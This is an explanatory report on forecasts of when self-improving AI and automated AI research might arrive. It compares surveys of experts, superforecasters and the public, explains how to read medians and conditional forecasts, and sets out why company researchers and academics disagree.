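# Forecasts of when self-improving AI will arrive, and how to judge claims that a breakthrough is near

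## What counts as self-improving AI, and two views of how it will arrive

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Its full form does not yet exist. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Companies are trying to get there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as noted in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology hosted in July 2025.

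Estimates of when self-improving AI will arrive range from a year or two to many decades. The range is wide partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use the same words for different events.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

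Good was partly answering a joke by B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no need to build a machine as clever as a man, since there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good's argument contains no date. It starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone intellectually, and doesn't specify how long that machine would take to build or how much each redesign would improve it. Good did forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but he presented this as personal opinion.

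Current versions of the argument start with less capable AI that can do the work of AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. They concentrate on software because an improved model can be used for research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if AI of that quality cost no more to run than today's systems.

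Several things would slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months no matter how many researchers there are. Whether the loop would speed up or fade depends on how much progress each addition to the workforce produces.

### The milestones that forecasts confuse

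AI already assists researchers. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The next milestone up is the Automated Coder, a term from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's August 2026 definition is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The engineers might still be of some use, since the definition only requires that losing them would be better for the company than losing the AI. The definition covers only coding, so a company with an Automated Coder could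 still depend on people to decide which experiments to run.

An automated researcher would make those decisions too. That takes research taste, the ability to choose which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks in AI research from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. The term "automated researcher" commonly means a system that could do all of these except perhaps the last. But it has no agreed definition, so when a company announces a target date for one, it matters which definition the company is using.

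Full automation of AI research means that AI systems drive the entire process, including strategy. The AI Futures Project's "Superhuman AI Researcher" meets this definition because its taste matches that of the best human researcher and it makes all human researchers obsolete. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a threshold that very nearly meets it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The note distinguishes timelines, the time until AI can automate coding or research, from takeoff, the time from then until AI is far beyond human ability.

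Unlike the other milestones, an intelligence explosion is a speed of progress rather than a skill. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Full automation might not cause one. Toner and colleagues describe a possible "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but each advance does too little to enable the next. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) within one year, and a 60% chance within three.

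The order of these steps is fairly uncontroversial. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 researchers described something like it. The terminology is much less settled. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI building itself, and Axios applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to AI that merely helps speed up AI research. A month later, Anthropic said we were "not there yet", but it was referring to AI that needs no people, so both statements can be true.

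Two engineers who share all of Lifland's probabilities from December 2025 could still give different answers when asked when AI will start to improve itself, because they might interpret the question differently. An engineer thinking of AI that speeds up AI research would say it already has. One thinking of the Automated Coder would say mid-2032, Lifland's median at the time. If that engineer meant superintelligence instead, the answer would be later still, probably by a year or more.

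### The trend view and the insight view

People who agree on the milestone can still disagree about how it will be reached. On the trend view, progress toward self-improving AI is gradual, and forecasters can date its arrival by extending measured trends. Anthropic defends this view by arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer (the neural-network design underneath today's language models) and mixture-of-experts (which sends each input through only part of a network), arrive years apart. In between, Anthropic says, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work.

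The obvious obstacle is research taste, and Anthropic concedes that people are still better at it. It suggests that models may eventually acquire taste, as they did the ability to explain why a joke is funny. Anthropic offers this as an analogy, without measurements, and it sells the models. But it also argues that AI research would speed up even if Claude never developed good taste, since each researcher could direct far more work.

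On the insight view, self-improving AI needs one or more new ideas, and present trends can't predict when they will arrive. Models might get better at running experiments without becoming good at choosing them, because the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more computing power and data. Anthropic describes this possibility and gives a successor to the Transformer as an example of an idea that might be missing, though it thinks the scenario unlikely. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to research "with big computers". TheSequence (2026), in *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning*, objects that almost every leading model of 2026 still has a Transformer in it somewhere. This is a fair point against the view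 that the old design was exhausted, but it has less force against the claim that automating research will take something more.

People who think current AI is missing something don't necessarily forecast distant dates. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models lack the capabilities they would need to be worth much across the economy, but he still expected "actual AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) within a decade or two.

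The two views lead to different expectations:

| What to watch | If the trend view is right | If the insight view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks AI completes | Keeps growing, from hours to weeks to months | Keeps growing for well-specified tasks, but levels off for open-ended research |
| Research taste | Improves from one model to the next, some way behind coding | Stays below that of good researchers until someone finds a new method |
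| Work left to people | Shrinks toward oversight | Stays much the same, or moves to new problems that AI cannot handle |
| Where the gains come from | More computing power and many small improvements | A recognizable new idea, followed by a jump |
| Warning before full automation | Years of visible approach | Perhaps very little |

In practice, the evidence is harder to sort than the table implies. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain evidence that seemed to contradict their view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a lack of general intelligence, while those expecting fast progress saw poor software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI took over a larger share of research tasks, the second group saw compounding progress, while the first thought AI was using up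 the tasks that are easy to specify and check and would stall on the rest. Data on the hardest tasks may also not appear until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each level of difficulty to the next.

An early result on research taste can also be read both ways. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 made research choices about as well as human experts. People who trust trends will see taste improving on schedule, while skeptics will point out that the tasks had verifiable answers, which most important research choices lack.

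A forecaster can hold both views at once. A smooth trend may be made of many separate insights, and the measured trends in AI certainly contain some. Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the software advances that drive progress, along with better data and more efficient training. Extending such a trend means assuming that ideas will keep coming at about the same rate. That assumption looks safer for coding than for research taste, so a forecaster might date the Automated Coder from trends and keep a very wide range for anything more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, comes close to this position. After ten years of watching supposed limits of current methods fall, Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about them, but regards two as plausible, that models do not keep learning on the job and that they need a great deal of data.

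### Who is forecasting

Three kinds of people count as experts on this question. AI researchers know the methods, though the AI Futures Project doubts that most of them have thought hard about forecasting. Staff at AI companies can see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. They tend to give the earliest dates. Specialists in AI forecasting, who need not be scientists, study trends and build models of progress. In a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the eight "experts" qualified through either technical AI research or experience forecasting AI, and one had a doctorate in computer science.

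Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many kinds of questions, but they are not experts on AI. The ten in METR's pilot had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or scored well on the public platform Good Judgment Open. Members of the public have neither a proven forecasting record nor AI expertise, so surveys of them are useful mainly for learning what people expect.

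### How to read a forecast

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event is as likely to have happened as not. People can easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will happen that year. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, but Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085 or never. The forecast therefore extends much further after the median than before it. A survey's median is usually the middle answer among respondents, and it can fall between two groups of answers without being close to either.

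Other forecasters fix the date and give a probability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. This implies a median before that date, but even if his estimate is right, there is up to a 40% chance that it won't happen by then. The definition of the milestone matters as much as the probability, because a model might carry out every step of training a successor while following a method that people designed.

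The wording of a question can change the forecast. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which results shifted a great deal depending on whether respondents were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, or by what year it would reach a given probability. The survey's median forecast was 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to an event, assuming something else is observed first. METR's pilot asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress before 2029. It measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The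 experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%.

Neither of the later figures is a prediction that the acceleration will happen, because neither includes the chance of the supposition coming true. The ordinary rule for combining them is

P(acceleration) = P(acceleration | supposition) × P(supposition) + P(acceleration | no supposition) × P(no supposition).

For a single forecaster who answered 8% and 18%, the rule caps the chance of the supposition at 8/18, or about 44%. The rule need not hold exactly for group medians, and only ten superforecasters took part. The gap between the two groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

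Some forecasts depend on a condition that isn't stated alongside the headline number. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Like all of the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, these assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. Someone who agrees with Halstead about the technology but thinks such a slowdown is likely would expect later dates.

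## What dates experts, forecasters and the public give

Most people who run surveys on the future of AI ask when it will match humans at all or nearly all work. Few ask about recursive self-improvement. An AI that could do every job could also do an AI researcher's job, so a forecast date for human-level AI is roughly the latest date for the automation of AI research. That automation could come much earlier because it involves only one occupation. A forecast of human-level AI doesn't tell us whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

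Depending on the group and the wording, the median date for human-level AI falls anywhere from 2033 to 2116.

### AI researchers in 2023

The largest of these surveys is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

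AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of two descriptions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is achieved when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calculated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116, based on 774 answers.

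These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the difference to economic deployment, which it says is necessary for full automation. But AI Impacts asked only whether the machines could be built. Respondents may have considered deployment anyway, or pictured particular jobs they couldn't imagine a machine doing. AI Impacts assigned the descriptions at random, so the gap can't be due to optimists answering one question and pessimists the other.

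The dates also depend on how AI Impacts processed the answers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the event 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The second group gave no probabilities for years after 2063, so their curves are extrapolated beyond that point, and the 2116 date rests partly on that extrapolation. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls, and prefers to pool the answers about tasks and occupations and report their spread. By that method, the median researcher thought full automation of tasks or occupations 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. A quarter of researchers gave it less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter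 gave it more than 60%.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked researchers about an intelligence explosion, describing an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Another group, told to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. A third group gave a median 10% chance of machines vastly better than humans at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. So the typical researcher took the feedback argument seriously but expected its effects to take decades.

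One question was closer to the automation of AI research. It was about how many years it would take before machines could do the job of "AI researcher". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, respondents skipped it more often than any other ordinary question, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

All of these answers are now three years old and predate the AI agents that forecasters now debate. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in the FAQ that results were coming soon. In early 2026 the review of the field still cited 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey of experts, but that figure reflects what AI researchers thought in October 2023, not what they think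 now.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute sends new questions every month to computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The largest group of experts, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks. Most members of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies, so they have probably thought about forecasting more than most people. The institute weights their answers to match the US population.

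The eighth wave of the LEAP survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, if it did.

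The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and the year 2047. It is easy to read 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees on AGI this century. For a single forecaster who gave all of the experts' median answers, the overall chance by 2050 would be

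0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The same forecaster would reach an overall 50% only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, which would happen in the late 2050s if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. Group medians may not combine this exactly, but the correction is large enough to matter when comparing LEAP with surveys that ask for an unconditional date.

LEAP also asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert expected models to reach a horizon of eight hours or more on software tasks, at 80% success, in 2030. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, and the median member of the public in 2037. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and all three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were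 between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Experts thus expect AI to do a day's programming reliably about twenty years before they expect AGI. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with AI research, because the AGI question covers law, management and every other desk job, and sets a limit on cost. A forecaster could expect fully automated AI research in the 2030s and still give 2050 for AGI. So the gap doesn't necessarily mean that experts agree with the insight view that coding skill isn't enough.

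Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also track changes in their views. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

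Forecasts differ less by profession than one might expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. Yet in the first three survey waves, industry staff as a group did not differ noticeably from economists, computer scientists or policy researchers. Only about a quarter of the industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP provides little evidence about the views of staff who see unreleased models. About half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

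The Forecasting Research Institute designed the fourth wave, in late 2025, around the idea that AI might speed up its own development. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives forecasts of coding scores, hiring, company valuations and data centers. These would change if AI were speeding up AI research, but most of them could also change for other reasons. Some panelists wrote that high valuations might just be a bubble.

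### The dispute over "rapid progress"

LEAP's most widely quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. They range from slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant, to rapid progress, where it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute's white paper originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match to reality. The figure appeared in press articles such as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

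But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match, not for that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forecaster also thinks that the panel would recognize rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly announce it 20% of the time if progress had been slower. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

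0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36.

This forecaster would answer 23% to a question about the world and 36% to a question about the panel's verdict. The answer to a question about the share of panelists is a number of people instead of a probability, and the best answer depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. Under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used, a forecaster should give the average share across all the futures they consider possible, which can be well above their own probability of rapid progress. Few people would work this out mid-survey, especially when the question was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

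The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It also defended the design, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless someone rules on whether it happened, and a panel vote provides that ruling. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the group is useful because it separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what the panelist expects others to say. These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability of rapid progress. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding scoreable questions about the panel.

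Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less could still pick "slow" as the closest match, but such an ambitious baseline may have made the other two scenarios seem more ordinary. In later waves the Forecasting Research Institute has used the scenarios as conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, gives estimates of catastrophic risk if progress is slow and if it is rapid. This avoids the problem, since panelists no longer have to say how likely each scenario is.

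### What evidence would change forecasters' minds

The pilot survey that METR ran with the institute was more relevant to self-improvement because it concerned the speed of progress. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth from any cause counted, including a surge in spending on chips, but both groups thought a surge in physical computing power was unlikely. They thought the most likely source of acceleration was better post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run.

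Supposing that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects moved the experts' median only from 20% to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' from 8% to 18%. A likelihood ratio makes the size of these changes easier to see. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, and it equals the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before. For a forecaster who went from 8% to 18%, it is

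(18/82) ÷ (8/92) ≈ 2.5.

Such a forecaster thinks AI is about two and a half times as likely to succeed at month-long projects in a world with the acceleration as in one without it. For a forecaster whose estimate rose from 20% to 20.5%, the ratio is about 1.03, so the success would be almost no evidence for the acceleration.

The experts' lack of movement has two possible explanations. They may think that winning at month-long projects has little to do with acceleration. Or they may already have expected AI to win. An expert who was 95% sure of this could go from 20% to 21% at most on learning that it had happened. We can't tell from the medians which explanation is right. Either way, the superforecasters named in advance an observation that would bring them close to the experts, which is more useful than an argument about whose general outlook is right.

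Other hypothetical developments did less to bring the experts and superforecasters together. Both groups said they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people about a day, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. One participant noted that the tasks were few and fixed, and expected developers to end up training for the test. METR also asked participants to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the participating experts thought acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Those superforecasters would apparently give more weight to a long, open-ended project that AI had completed than to experts' opinion of what it could do.

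Experts and superforecasters disagreed about what acceleration would lead to. METR asked them how likely four extreme events were, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained when both groups supposed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. The experts generally assumed that such an acceleration meant AGI, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did and expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

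With 18 participants, a couple of different answers could have moved either median substantially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the rise to 18%, the median answer of ten superforecasters, when it discusses whether automated research will speed up AI.

### People who work on AI risk

Specialists in AI safety expect AGI much sooner. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) has answers from 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In February 2026 the organizers asked in what year there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030.

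Differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the 17-year gap between these dates and LEAP's. The definition used here is stricter in one way, because it includes physical jobs, which LEAP's leaves out. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier for computer work alone. It is looser in other ways, because it allows AI to fail at a tenth of roles and doesn't require a commercial product or a vote.

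Selection better explains the narrow spread of answers. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to build a career around its dangers, so few such people become AI safety leaders. Commenters on the survey added that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a particular outlook, and that some attendees had read the same memos before answering. An organizer accepted the general point about selection but thought the memos had less influence. The narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that the answer is known, since it may only show that people who talk to one another agree.

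The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers 111 national security professionals, 93% of whom had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili said that most of them expected AGI-like systems "within a few very short years" and superintelligence soon after. Selection may have affected this result too, because these are the security professionals who deal with AI, and the project's partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

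### Markets, AI forecasters and forecasts of self-improvement itself

According to the 2026 review of the field, prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Unlike survey respondents, traders on these markets have money or reputation at stake. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that the markets game their resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Clear criteria would be especially hard to write for a market on self-improvement, since AI companies and journalists use the term in different ways.

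AI systems now make forecasts too, and they are good at ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. But whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion is a conditional question, and AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's post.

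For the personal blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist had OpenAI's Astra calculate when AI might begin building smarter versions of itself and had Claude check the result. The blogger had guessed 2027, and the models gave a later date. Their forecast deserves little weight, because a model's record on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that it can date something without precedent. The models were also probably trained on many of the human forecasts.

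The most direct forecasts of automated AI research come from individuals who follow the subject closely. Several of them moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after a new report from METR. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody had slowed development. Mowshowitz also thought that many of the others were reacting late to things the AI companies had been reporting for months, which would mean that part of the shift reflects old evidence.

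### Why the dates differ

| Group and date | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could be built for every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |
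| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI can automate more than 90% of roles | 2033 |

Question wording has the largest measured effect on the dates. AI Impacts' two descriptions produced dates 69 years apart among randomly chosen members of the same population, while only 17 years separate LEAP's experts from the AI safety leaders. The first and third rows don't show that experts' dates moved from 2047 to 2050 as AI improved, because the respondents, the event and the treatment of "never" all changed. Where the question stayed the same, as in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, dates moved earlier.

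Sampling probably explains most of the gap between AI safety leaders' forecasts and everyone else's. Non-response seems to matter less, at least in AI Impacts' survey, although 85% of the researchers it reached did not answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views about AI risk little reason to respond more than others. AI Impacts found that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part, and those with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely. The latter expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other researchers did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a date somewhat earlier than 2047.

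Surveys also differ in whom they count as experts. In METR's pilot, the experts were mostly people with experience of forecasting AI, and they thought acceleration much more likely than the superforecasters did. LEAP's experts are a broader group, and in the eighth wave they gave later dates than the superforecasters for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. So superforecasters are not always the more cautious group. When they are, their caution may not reflect better judgment. Todd (2026) concludes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts did.

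## Why researchers disagree: a clear path or a missing insight

Surveys collect dates but few reasons, so the interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 are more useful for understanding why researchers disagree. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

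Researchers disagree about whether a fairly clear, continuous path already leads to the automation of AI research or whether large obstacles remain. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that, of the 21 people who clearly addressed this question, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labor of human AI researchers. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path. The academics' answers varied more, and several thought progress would take conceptual breakthroughs.

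One professor who saw no obstacles expected AI to search through the huge number of choices that go into building a model, such as its training settings, and to keep whatever improved performance. The professor thought this would automate the work of a PhD student, given enough computing power. A PhD student in the study disagreed, saying that current language models couldn't come up with ideas that change a field.

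Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed doubts at some point about explosive growth. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether each improvement would help produce the next one, and how soon.

The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who consider the subject silly were less likely to be invited and probably less likely to accept. Even if the 21 answers had come from a random sample, the margin of error on "12 of 21" would be about 21 percentage points. Field alone devised the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and Claude then sorted participants into positions such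 as "clear path" and "major obstacles". There was no second human coder, so the study can't show how often another reader would have sorted them differently.

### Why company researchers and academics see it differently

The participants gave three explanations for the divide: believers choose to work at AI companies, company researchers see progress up close, and companies have a commercial interest in hype.

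Selection is a plausible explanation, but it is hard to test. AI companies offer believers enormous salaries and research budgets, while academia discourages them. One PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Selection also affects who leaves. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several skeptics of scaling who left leading companies to build something else. To separate selection from the effect of working at a company, researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined, which later interviews can't reliably establish.

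The four former company researchers had also seen progress from the inside, but unlike their old colleagues, they had mixed views. This is weak evidence that closeness to the work doesn't fully explain the disagreement. However, they may have left because of their doubts, and what they saw may be out of date.

Better evidence of how close self-improving AI is emerged in 2026. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's report changed the minds of some experts who had thought self-improvement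 was further off.

So outsiders who saw the company's internal evidence moved toward the insiders' view. This suggests company researchers have some information that academics lack, and aren't only repeating what their colleagues believe. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so academics still can't examine it. METR's estimate also concerned well-defined tasks, where many skeptics already expected progress.

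Hype is a better explanation for public announcements than for what people told Field. The participants were anonymous, so they had little to gain from exaggerating, although they may sincerely believe things that suit their employers. Since the interviews, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. A warning can also be good advertising, but a request for tools to slow the work is unlikely to attract investors.

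Commercial interest also affects the skeptics. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), was worth about $32 billion in July 2026 without releasing a product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a startup, AMI Labs, on the premise that large language models need replacing. Both companies are worth more if investors believe today's leading companies are missing something.

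### Learning on the job

The participants who expected obstacles named several things that AI might lack. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while working. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights then stay fixed. A model can use a document that a user gives it, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

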